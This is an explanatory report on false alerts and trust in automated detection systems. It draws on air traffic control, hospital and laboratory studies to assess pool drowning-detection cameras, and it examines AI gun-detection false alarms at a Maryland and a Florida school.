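Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert from software when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close to each other. They also get many false alerts, so Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect in controllers' records in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*. They used aircraft tracks to work out whether each of 495 alerts was true and what the controller did. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58%.

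Air traffic control centres with more false alerts had more alerts that got no response, but there was no evidence that their controllers were ignoring true alerts or responding later. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), the conference version of the study, describes data from five facilities and reports that those with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other.

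A missing response to an alert can be harmless. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found that most alerts got no response, and that many were so brief that the controller must already have dealt with the situation. The records show that controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came, because they were already watching the traffic and had seen the problem develop.

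The alerts were also much more reliable than hospital alarms. Even where false alerts were most common, 42% of alerts were true. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by Getty and colleagues, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, people responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true and clearly more slowly when only 25% were. The controllers may therefore never have had enough false alerts to cause a cry-wolf effect. The study compared only five facilities, so it could also have missed a small effect.

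*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) did find a harmful effect in a similar laboratory task, in which student pilots used an alert for nearby traffic. As the system became more prone to false alarms, the students complied with it less, though they did better at their other task. They seem to have shifted their attention to the task where it was more useful. The working controllers had much more experience than the students, and watching traffic was their main job.

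Estimates of how many air traffic conflict alerts are unnecessary depend on the method. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of alerts for aircraft between airports were unnecessary, based partly on whether and when controllers responded. That is a reasonable way to estimate unnecessary alerts, but it can't reveal a cry-wolf effect, because an alert that a controller wrongly ignored might look like a nuisance alert.

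Air traffic controllers can also face alerts that are almost never real. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers an airspace in West Africa that had 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, about one a day. Experts judged 313 of them false. Response times from such a control room would be a better guide for pools than those from any hospital ward.

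### From a hospital bed to a pool

The next table compares these alert loads with the figures for pools. The last column is only a rough comparison, because some researchers counted alarms that were technically true and others counted alarms that needed action.

| Setting | Number of alerts | Share real or needing action |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, San Francisco | 187 audible per bed per day | 11% of the heart-rhythm alarms judged |
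| Children's hospital, 2014–2015 | About 21 per hour of filming | 0.4% |
| Conflict alerts in the 2009 study | 495 analysed | 55% |
| Conflict alerts in West Africa | About 1 a day | 0.6% |
| Logan City's pools | 3,117 logged | 0.2% |
| Example pool at the ISO limit, counting only unnoticed drownings | 5 a day | 0.009% |

A nurse with two intensive care patients would hear about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift if the alarms were spread evenly over the day. A lifeguard who answers a fifth of the alerts at the example pool checks about 350 a year, fewer than the nurse would hear in two shifts. But the share of alerts that are real is no higher at the pool than in the hospital, and may be far lower.

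Habituation therefore applies poorly to drowning alerts. Hours may pass between watch vibrations, which gives the lifeguard's reaction time to recover. A rare alert may even break the monotony of a quiet session, which would explain why one lifeguard in ukactive's survey said false alarms helped them stay focused. The exception is when alerts cluster, such as when a dark line on the pool floor sets off one after another. Because ISO's limit is an average, a pool can comply with it and still have 20 false alerts on one sunny afternoon.

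Overload is a problem at pools too, but it comes from watching the swimmers rather than from handling alerts. Five alerts a day take up little of a lifeguard's time, but a crowded pool can overload them, as the workload ratings in the animated-pool study by Sharpe and colleagues suggest. Since alerts become more frequent as the number of bathers rises, they tend to arrive when the lifeguard has the least attention to spare. The plant simulation suggests that people this busy start to skip alarms they would otherwise check. A lifeguard who is already helping a child out of the water can't verify an alert from the far end of the pool, however much they trust the system.

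Learning to discount alerts is the effect that transfers best to lifeguards, because it depends on the share of alerts that are real, not on how many there are. It can also happen quickly. If a quarter of all alerts were real, the chance of 11 in a row being false would be only about 4%. A lifeguard who has answered one alert per shift for 11 shifts, all of them false, therefore has good reason to think that fewer than a quarter are real. Getty's volunteers had already slowed down when a quarter were real. New staff may learn to discount alerts even faster from their colleagues, and many lifeguards will never get a real alert that would change their minds.

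Lifeguards won't necessarily take ten minutes to respond, as the nurses did. A lifeguard can often check an alert by turning their head, while a nurse has to leave one patient to see another. Lifeguards also know that a swimmer without air can't wait. In the plant simulation, most people kept checking warnings even when nine out of ten were false, because checking was quick. But no one has tested whether people keep checking when 519 out of 520 alerts need no rescue, or over months instead of minutes.

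Lifeguards who have learned to discount alerts might still check each one, but only glance at the water instead of searching it properly, because they expect to find nothing. Wolfe's visual search experiment also suggests this, since verifying an alert is a search for something that is hardly ever there. A pool's log would record both a glance and a proper search as an answered alert.

In the air traffic study, controllers did well overall because they had usually seen the conflict coming, but they complied less with alerts about conflicts that were hard to visualise. The same could happen at pools, which install detection systems to find swimmers the lifeguard hasn't seen, perhaps because glare or other bathers hide them. Those swimmers may still be hard to see when the lifeguard's watch vibrates.

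## When do operators trust an alert system too little or too much?

People tend to trust an alert system too little when they often see it give false alarms, and too much when its misses are rare or go unnoticed. Both can happen at a pool, so a lifeguard may doubt the alerts and still watch the water less closely while the system is silent.

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley define disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation, as when a lifeguard leaves the smartwatch in a drawer. They define misuse as overreliance on automation, as when a lifeguard stops scanning the deep end because the cameras cover it. They write that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers ignored the base rate when they weighed false alarms against misses. They also describe automation abuse, in which designers or managers automate a task without considering how this will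 affect the people who do it, and which can lead to disuse or misuse.

The evidence on these errors is borrowed from laboratories, aviation and medicine, and some of it fits pools better than the rest.

### Trust is an attitude and use is a behaviour

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that someone or something will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Using the automation is a behaviour, and trust is only one of its causes. A lifeguard may trust the system and still not answer an alert because they are holding up a child in the water, while another may think the system is useless and check every alert because the pool's rules require it. So a manager can't infer lifeguards' trust from a log of answered alerts, or use an attitude survey to predict what they will do.

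Lee and See give examples of operators trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefits.

A lifeguard whose trust in a system is right on average can still trust it too much or too little at a given place or time, because the system's ability varies. The systems in ukactive's tests, for example, were less reliable in corners, so a lifeguard who trusts the cameras equally everywhere trusts them too much there. Lee and See call trust "specific" when it varies with a system's ability, between functions or from moment to moment. A lifeguard with specific trust might trust the system to find a body on the pool floor but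 not a struggling swimmer, and trust it less when the sun is low.

People base their trust in automation on what Lee and See call its performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). Reputation and gossip also matter, especially to people who have not used the system yet. New lifeguards may hear claims like one from the pool operator BlueFit, cited in Lynxight's *Will AI Make Lifeguards Stop Watching the Water?* BlueFit reports that in tests, experienced lifeguards who were actively looking for a submerged person noticed less than half of what the system did. A lifeguard who believes this could reasonably conclude that the system monitors the pool better than lifeguards do. Lynxight doesn't describe the tests, so readers can't judge how much trust in the system the claim justifies.

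One result that Lee and See cite suggests that choosing sceptical lifeguards would not prevent misuse. In a 1993 experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, although they call for more research.

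### Do false alarms and misses have separate effects?

Joachim Meyer, a researcher on warning systems, distinguished compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (relaxing when there is no alarm). If people respond rationally, compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are real, and reliance on how often nothing is wrong when the system is silent. False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

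Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this prediction with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007). The students used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's value left a permitted range, which happened in half of the 30-second trials.

One group had no aid, and another had a perfect aid that spoke a warning whenever the gauge went out of range. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One caught all 40 failures in the main part of the experiment but gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

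The table shows how well each group detected failures and how fast they responded. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well people distinguish real events from everything else. A person who guesses scores zero, and higher scores are better:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

| Aid | Sensitivity (d′) | Average response time after a true alarm |
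|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 seconds |

As predicted, the misses led students to check the gauge themselves while the aid was silent, which took attention away from the joystick task. These students overlooked only 5% of the problems the aid missed. They still complied with its alarms, answering them as fast as students with the perfect aid did.

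False alarms reduced compliance, as Meyer predicted, but they seem to have reduced reliance too. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But their tracking was worse even before any alarm had sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 in the group with the miss-prone aid and no more than 131 in the other two groups. The difference between the two imperfect aids could have been due to chance, but the difference between the false-alarm aid and the perfect aid was clear.

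Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage trust in the whole system because they are so noticeable. A person usually recognises a false alarm at once, but may discover a miss late or never. The number of interruptions could also explain the loss of trust, because the group using the system prone to false alarms heard far more alarms than any other.

The groups had only eight students each, and other experiments by some of the same researchers had mixed results. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone. An aid prone to misses drew their eyes away from a surveillance task, and one prone to false alarms made them slower to shift their attention after an alert. The researchers considered this consistent with Meyer's model. Dixon and colleagues later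 pointed out that false alarms had also drawn people's attention to the gauges, which the model does not predict. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, however, a system that gave four false alarms for every miss improved performance, while systems prone to misses made it worse.

Relying less on alerts isn't necessarily bad at a pool. The students who stopped relying on their aid did worse at a second task, but a lifeguard who stops relying on the cameras does their job by watching the water. False alerts could therefore protect swimmers a little by reminding staff that the system makes mistakes. This benefit is uncertain, though, because the students who got false alarms watched the gauge more but still detected failures less well than students with no aid.

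### Can an alert system be worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) synthesized earlier experiments and estimated that people perform worse with a diagnostic aid than without one if the aid is right less than about 70% of the time. The students' results fit this estimate, since both imperfect aids were right 60% of the time and, taken together, led to worse detection than no aid.

Other results make a fixed limit doubtful. In the chemical plant simulation by Manzey and colleagues, people coped well with warnings that were mostly false, as long as they had time to check them. People's accuracy without the aid should also matter. An aid that is right 70% of the time could help someone who is usually wrong but make an expert who follows it less accurate.

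Wiczorek and Meyer tested an aid of exactly this quality and a better one. They asked 80 students in Tel Aviv to classify products as intact or faulty by the length of bars on a screen. Half of the products were faulty. After a second, an aid suggested rejecting the product or letting it pass. Both suggestions were right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the others. The researchers set the difficulty so that a student working alone would do better than the 70% aid but worse than the 90% aid.

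Each student first made 60 decisions alone and then, after practising with the aid, 200 with it. In both parts, half of the students found out after each decision whether they had been right. The percentages in this table are converted from the sensitivity scores, assuming no bias towards either answer.

| Who decided | Sensitivity (d′) | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.79 | 81% correct |
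| Better aid alone | 2.6 | 90% |
| Students with better aid, no feedback | 2.0 | 84% |
| Students with better aid, feedback | 2.48 | 89% |
| Weaker aid alone | 1.05 | 70% |
| Students with weaker aid, with or without feedback | 1.6 | 79% |

Students would have scored highest by always following the better aid or always ignoring the weaker one. Instead, they sometimes ignored the better aid (disuse) and sometimes followed the weaker one (misuse). Without feedback, the better aid did not measurably improve their decisions. The weaker aid made their decisions slightly worse, because it was worse at the task than they were.

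Wiczorek and Meyer found that students' confidence in themselves did not predict how much they used either of two aids. Trust in the aid predicted reliance only weakly, with a correlation of 0.31, and did not predict compliance. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 3.48 after the students had worked alone, and average trust after practice was 3.35 for the better aid and 2.53 for the weaker one. According to a popular theory, people go with whichever is higher, their trust in a system or their confidence in themselves. Students with the weaker aid should therefore have worked alone, but they didn't.

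Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, feeling they should contribute something themselves but also take some of its advice. If lifeguards do the same, they may give the system some weight whatever its quality, even if they say they don't trust it.

In the experiment, feedback helped students use the better aid but did not stop them from following the weaker one. Students learned whether they had been right even when the aid's advice was to let a product pass. Lifeguards get much less feedback. A lifeguard who checks an alert usually learns whether it was real, but one who relies on the absence of an alert learns of a mistake only if a swimmer comes to harm or someone else notices the emergency.

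A pool operator can judge a detection system better by asking which emergencies the system and the lifeguard would each miss than by comparing its accuracy with the 70% limit. That accuracy depends on what is counted. A system is right far more than 70% of the time if every moment counts as a judgement, simply because hardly anyone is drowning, but even an excellent system is right less than 1% of the time if only alerts count.

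### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers call it "complacency" when people don't check automation carefully enough because things seem to be going well. Automation bias is a tendency to follow a machine's advice in place of other evidence. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission), which is the dangerous error for a lifeguard.

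In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues describe experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which students monitored a simulated flight, some with an automated aid. The researchers told them the aid could fail but the other instruments were completely reliable. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Students with an imperfect aid were more likely to make errors than those without one.

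In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect both experts and novices. They found that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for attention. A lifeguard who also has to answer questions and stop children from running has more competing tasks than one who only watches the water.

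Lynxight is more hopeful. It calls complacency a question of how managers organise supervision, and advises them not to change scanning routines or rotations after installation. It also acknowledges that teams may quietly lengthen their rotations because they are relying on the cameras. The advice is sensible, but if the 2010 review is right, telling lifeguards to keep watching will not be enough.

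"Complacency" may also be the wrong word for much of this behaviour. Alberdi and colleagues point out that the term puts the blame on the operator, although the cause is often the tool's design. According to Wickens and Dixon, people may know that an aid is unreliable and still choose to depend on it so that they can attend to other work. That choice can be reasonable when someone is busy.

Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases but increased them on others, even though readers reported distrusting it. Alberdi and colleagues identify several ways in which such a tool could make a person miss something, and most have a plausible equivalent at a pool:

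- **Less searching.** Readers learn, correctly, that an area without a mark seldom contains cancer, so they search it less. Lifeguards could learn the same about water for which the system gives no alert.
- **Waiting for confirmation.** A reader who would have recalled a patient on moderate suspicion may wait to see whether the software agrees. A lifeguard who is unsure about a swimmer may wait for the watch to vibrate, and lose the seconds that the system was supposed to save.
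- **Lack of time.** False marks take time to examine, which leaves less time for the rest of the image. While a lifeguard checks a false alert at one end of the pool, nobody may be watching the other.
- **Shared responsibility.** People may make less effort when they share a task with others, and the mere presence of a tool could have a similar effect.

None of these requires strong trust. In ukactive's survey, 17% of users admitted to concentrating less with a system, but a lifeguard who waits for confirmation may feel they are concentrating as hard as ever. A pool that measures only trust or self-reported attention could miss all four.

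### How much would overreliance cost?

The effect of reliance on safety depends on how often the lifeguard and the system miss the same emergency. Take a lifeguard who detects 67% of drowning swimmers, which is the average that Laxton and colleagues found with clips of a crowded wave pool. Add a system that detects 82%, close to the result for the standard dummy among swimmers in ukactive's tests. These figures come from very different tests, so they serve only as an illustration. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more or less likely, then:

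Share missed by both = lifeguard's miss rate × system's miss rate = 0.33 × 0.18 = 0.06

Suppose the lifeguard relies on the system so heavily that their own detection rate drops to 40%. The 40% figure is hypothetical, and no one has measured how far detection falls at a real pool.

| Situation | Lifeguard misses | System misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 33% | – | 33% |
| System working, lifeguard watches as before | 33% | 18% | 6% |
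| System working, lifeguard relies on it | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| System blind or switched off, lifeguard still relies on it | 60% | 100% | 60% |

Overreliance nearly doubles the misses, from 6% to 11%, but this is still a third of what the lifeguard would miss alone. A lifeguard who noticed nothing but responded to every alert would bring the total to 18%. On these figures, a pool with a working system is safer than one without, no matter how badly the lifeguard watches.

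The danger is in the last row of the table. If the lifeguard doesn't know that a camera has failed, or that the system can't see into one corner, swimmers there are worse off than if the pool had never bought it. Suppose that a share b of all emergencies happens in such places or at such times:

Total misses = (1 − b) × 11% + b × 60%

The total stays below 33% until b reaches about 45%, so most pools would still benefit on average. But some of the risk would move to people who swim in a blind spot. Alberdi and colleagues warn that something similar can happen in medicine: an aid can lower the risk for the average patient but raise it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group.

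The calculation also assumes that lifeguards recognise every real emergency for which they get an alert. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, separate detection from classification because software can help a doctor notice a spot on an X-ray, but the cancer still goes undiagnosed if the doctor judges the spot to be harmless. Lifeguards in the study by Laxton and colleagues recognised 83.3% of drowning swimmers shown alone on a screen. If they recognised the same share of drowning swimmers after an alert, the system would lead to a rescue in only 68% of emergencies (0.82 × 0.833), and total misses would rise from 6% to about 10%. Poor verification would then add almost as many misses as the drop in the lifeguard's own watching. Together, the two problems would raise misses to 19%.

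### When the lifeguard and the system miss the same swimmer

The 6% and 11% assume independent misses, which is unlikely at a real pool. Strigini and colleagues add a term to the formula to allow for this:

Share missed by both = (lifeguard's miss rate × system's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the emergencies that are hard for one are also hard for the other. It is positive if they tend to be the same ones, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. To see its effect, suppose that half of all emergencies happen in quiet, clear water and half in a crowd. The average miss rates are still 33% and 18%, but both are higher in a crowd:

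| | Quiet, clear water | Crowd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeguard misses | 13% | 53% | 33% |
| System misses | 6% | 30% | 18% |
| Both miss | 1% | 16% | 8% |

The average joint miss rate rises from 6% to 8%, and nearly all the joint misses happen in the crowd. At worst, the lifeguard would miss every swimmer the system missed, and the rate would be 18%. An operator who measured only the two averages could not tell whether the true rate was 6%, 8% or 18%.

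Crowding is the clearest reason to expect lifeguards and cameras to miss some of the same swimmers. It made both perform worse in tests, and other swimmers can block the view of a lifeguard or an overhead camera. Lynxight says its cameras cover every part of the pool from at least two angles, which should reduce this problem but can't remove it in a packed pool.

Low sun and broken water can spoil the views of a lifeguard and an overhead camera at once, though glare may not affect an underwater camera. Software trained mostly on evenly lit indoor pools might also do worst on a bright outdoor afternoon, when lifeguards struggle to see too. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When AI and radiologists miss the same thing*, the radiologist Martin Willemink explains a similar problem in medical imaging, where a model trained on scans from one manufacturer's machines may fail on another's.

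Wiczorek and Meyer recommend combining people and decision aids only when their abilities complement each other, for example because they use different information. At a pool, a camera's position may therefore matter more than its average detection rate. An underwater camera with a modest detection rate could prevent more deaths than one with a higher rate that films the water from the lifeguard's angle.

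Strigini and colleagues use invented but realistic figures for cancer screening, in which readers with software miss 18.9% of cancers. If the software made only a tenth as many errors on the easy 90% of cases, readers would still miss 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult 10% would reduce misses to 17.1%, because readers depend on the software much more in those cases. A supplier who improves drowning detection in quiet lanes may therefore raise the system's score without saving many more swimmers.

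### Why lifeguards can't learn the miss rate on the job

Lifeguards soon learn that most alerts don't require a rescue, but they take far longer to learn how often the system misses an emergency. In the earlier example, once every five years a swimmer at the pool drowns without the lifeguard noticing, and the system detects 80% of such cases. It would miss one about every 25 years, which is longer than most people work as lifeguards.

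Even a bad system can encourage reliance, because its silence is almost always correct. At this pool, the system's silence would be misleading on only one day in 8,750. If someone had secretly switched the system off, its silence would be misleading on one day in 1,750. Nobody at the poolside could notice the difference between silence that is correct on 99.99% of days and silence that is correct on 99.94%. Meyer's model predicts that misses will reduce reliance, and they did in the laboratory, but the students tested there knew what kind of error to expect and had dozens of misses to learn from.

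Strigini and colleagues expect the same to be true of doctors who use screening software. Cancers are rare among the people screened, and the software seldom misses one, so doctors may not see enough misses to notice a change in the miss rate and adapt to it.

Lifeguards could learn from less serious incidents, which happen more often, but only if they notice that the system gave no alert. A lifeguard who sees a tired child and goes in at once has no reason to check the watch, and may have acted before any alert was due.

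Lynxight argues that a few alerts a day guard against complacency by keeping the watch in regular use. Regular alerts show staff that the system is on, but not whether it misses incidents, since a system that can't detect swimmers in one corner may send just as many alerts from the rest of the pool.

If a pool has one unnoticed drowning every five years, staff would need 70 years to conclude from experience that a system detects more than 80% of emergencies. They would have to see 14 detections without a miss, because a system that detects only 80% still has about a 4% chance of detecting 14 in a row, just below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Staff could run 14 tests with a dummy in an afternoon, but the results would apply only to the places and conditions they tested.

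## What has happened when people verified alerts from other AI cameras?

In two well-documented cases, AI cameras at American schools flagged a harmless object as a gun, people checked the alert, and police still came looking for a gunman. At a school in Maryland, reviewers correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the principal didn't notice the cancellation and reported the alert anyway, so the failure was mainly in how the decision was passed on. At a school in Florida, the vendor's reviewers misjudged an image of a boy holding a clarinet and sent it to the police.

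The school cases are worth studying because a lifeguard's check seldom leaves such a detailed record, but what happened in schools may not apply to pools. The cases also reached the news because something went wrong, whereas an alert that a reviewer correctly dismisses goes unreported. They can therefore show how verification fails, but not how often.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

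On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was waiting for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. He had a bag of Doritos. Omnilert software, which searches the school district's camera footage for guns, flagged him as possibly holding a gun.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) sets out the district's procedure. Trained safety staff review each alert, then either cancel it or validate it and call the police. Principals and other staff receive alerts and cancellations only to keep them informed. The table combines the district's timeline with details from a lawsuit that the four students filed in November 2026, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has yet ruled on the lawsuit's claims.

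| Time | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 pm | Omnilert's software | Flagged a gun with 90% confidence (lawsuit) |
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Approved the image and forwarded the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal | Reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct |
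| 7:21 pm | Police | Sent officers to the school (lawsuit) |
| 7:23 pm | First officer | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

At least six police cars came. Citing the complaint, Simpson (2026) reports in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* that officers, several with their guns drawn, ordered the four boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. The officers had not seen the cancellation.

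Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why the principal had reported a cancelled alert. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal told them she noticed the message only after police had told her they had cleared the school grounds.

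The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says instead that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*. If so, judgement failed as well as handover. The inspector general's account seems more likely because it explains how the phone could have hidden the message, but it relies partly on the principal's own word.

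Training may also have been a problem. Investigators heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but the district could not produce attendance logs. *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a UA.News summary of an Ars Technica report, states that this principal had received no training.

UA.News also reports that the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. The call that officers answered left out that doubt and described a suspicious person with a weapon. The lawsuit claims that the officers had the picture with them but did not look at it before drawing their guns. WMAR-2 News reported that several of them looked at it afterwards and decided the object looked more like a bag. If the lawsuit is right, the officers could have recognised the mistake from the picture, but they acted on the spoken report.

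Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Sending an alert to more people makes it less likely that everyone overlooks a real gun, but it also lets more people restart a response that reviewers have stopped. The inspector general asked the district to reconsider how many people receive alerts. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

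Allen's family asked whether the system had singled him out because he is Black. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which analyzes moving objects and does not use race or gender. That doesn't settle the question, because software can make more errors with some groups of people even if race is not one of its inputs. A count of false alerts by skin tone would be a better test, but ukactive's research on pools also lacked one. Allen's grandfather also doubted that the principal would have called the police about white students, and inspecting the software can't resolve that doubt.

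Less than three weeks later, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same district. They searched the school and found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County Schools* (2025).

### How many of the school alerts were real?

The inspector general also examined the outcomes of alerts from November 2023 to November 2025. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district required a call to the police.

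Based on these figures, out of 10,000 flagged objects, the monitoring system would filter out roughly 9,600 and forward 400, and fewer than four of those would need the police. The predictive value is below 0.04% before filtering and below 1% after it. If filtering removes no real guns, a forwarded alert is 25 times as likely to be real as an unfiltered one, but the published figures don't show whether any real guns were removed.

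The lawsuit describes the same result as a false positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews explains that this figure overstates the software's errors because some alerts were for replica weapons or for objects that deserved a closer look. Those alerts resemble nuisance alerts at a pool.

Engel told WMAR-2 News that the district gets 12 false positives a day. That would be almost 8,800 over two years, which fits the "thousands of alerts" in The Baltimore Banner's report. Each of the 165 schools would average one false alert about every two weeks. The district's central safety staff would see all 12 each day, so they get much more practice at telling a gun from a phone or a snack than a principal who sees only one school's alerts.

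About 0.2% of alerts at Logan City's pools led to a rescue, a similarly low success rate. But the Logan figures come from the council that operates the system, while Maryland's come from an outside inspector who could also examine the procedures.

When the software misses a gun, reviewers receive no alert, so they can't correct the mistake. In January 2025, a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. The gunman was too far from the cameras for the system to detect the weapon, according to CNN reporting cited in The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). A student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the system's installer in May 2026. Lifeguards are better placed because they also watch the water and may notice a swimmer the system missed.

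### The clarinet that passed human review

ZeroEyes, another vendor of gun-detection software, sends flagged images to an operations centre staffed by military and police veterans. If they think the threat is real, they alert the school and the police. ZeroEyes (2026) states in a press release that alerts can go out as little as three to five seconds after detection, so a reviewer may have only a few seconds to decide.

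On 9 December 2025, the software flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The boy was wearing camouflage for a themed dress-up day and, according to the police report obtained by News 6, holding a clarinet like a shouldered rifle (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County school on lockdown*, 2025). Human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police (Reason's *Brickbat*, 2025), and the school went into lockdown.

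According to The Washington Post, an officer searched classrooms but found no gunman and heard no commotion. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on closer review of the image, the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found the boy with the clarinet. Police took no further action.

The handover worked better here than at Kenwood. The reviewers had made the wrong decision, but the people who looked again told the officer about their doubts during the search, before the officer met the boy. At Kenwood, the correct decision made no difference even though it came 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

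ZeroEyes does not accept that its reviewers made an error. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that sending police was better than not sending them, and that superintendents and police chiefs want an alert even if there is only "a fraction of a doubt". Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, argues that if a computer has already flagged a gun and seconds may matter, a person will err on the side of calling it a weapon.

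Marlow describes something close to automation bias, but the clarinet case can't show whether that was the cause. A reviewer who followed the software too readily would have made the same decision as one who deliberately forwarded every doubtful image.

Whether a low standard of proof is sensible depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as it does when a lifeguard decides whether to answer an alert. Suppose that ignoring a real gunman is 100 times as bad as sending armed police to a school for nothing. By the same rule as for pool alerts, police should then go whenever the probability of a gun is above about 1%, and it is surely higher than that when an image looks like a boy aiming a rifle at a door. But police should not go to every alert that Omnilert forwarded in Baltimore County, because fewer than 1% of those needed them, so the second check by the district's own staff was worthwhile.

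The ratio of 100 is invented, and reasonable people could choose a much higher one. They would also have to consider some easily overlooked harms of false reports. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network told The Washington Post that false reports risk alarm fatigue, as well as dangerous situations when armed police arrive expecting a shooter. The Kenwood students faced that danger. According to the complaint, one officer thanked them for not running away, which "would have been a real problem".

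### Coastal cameras in Australia

Some Australian coastal cameras also rely on a remote check, but rescuers respond to the alerts. The Conversation describes cameras at hazardous sites chosen from records of past incidents. If a wave sweeps a fisher off the rocks, the software detects it and within seconds alerts the emergency services, who confirm the emergency and send help.

Swimming at unpatrolled beaches contributed to Australia's 357 drowning deaths in the year to June 2025, so the need for the system is clear. But the article only describes how the system is meant to work. It gives no figures for alerts, rescues or needless call-outs, so we can't tell from it how well people validate the alerts in practice.

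Checking an alert from a camera watching the sea is probably harder than recognising a gun in a photograph. A reviewer who opens the live picture may see only waves, either because the alert was false or because the person has gone under. A pool lifeguard who sees nobody has the same problem, as in the Sydney case of the person trapped beneath a boom, but can walk around the pool or get into the water. On an unpatrolled beach, the reviewer may have nobody to ask for a second look.

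Coastal reviewers may have more time to decide, though, because rescuers have further to travel. If a boat takes 15 minutes to arrive, a 30-second check lengthens the wait by about 3%. At a pool, where the lifeguard may be ten seconds away, the same check would take three times as long as reaching the swimmer. Coastal services could also send the boat straight away and recall it if the alert was false. A false alert would then waste some fuel and crew time and could delay help for someone else, but this is far less dangerous than sending officers with drawn guns.

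### Where a pool differs

The table compares the three settings. The entries for coastal cameras describe the intended procedure.

| | School gun alert | Coastal alert | Pool alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Vendor's reviewers and, in Baltimore County, school safety staff | Emergency services | A lifeguard at the pool |
| What they can see | Images and video | Images and video | The water, and sometimes an image |
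| Who responds | Armed police | Rescue crews | Usually the same lifeguard |
| Main cost of a false response | Fear, and possibly injury or death | Crews unavailable elsewhere | Attention taken from other swimmers |

The lifeguard's main advantage is being able to look at the scene. An image was enough to correct both school errors because the task was to identify an object. After a drowning alert, a lifeguard often needs to know what a swimmer will do next, which a photograph can't show. Live video helps, but a lifeguard who walks to the water's edge can also call out to the swimmer or go in.

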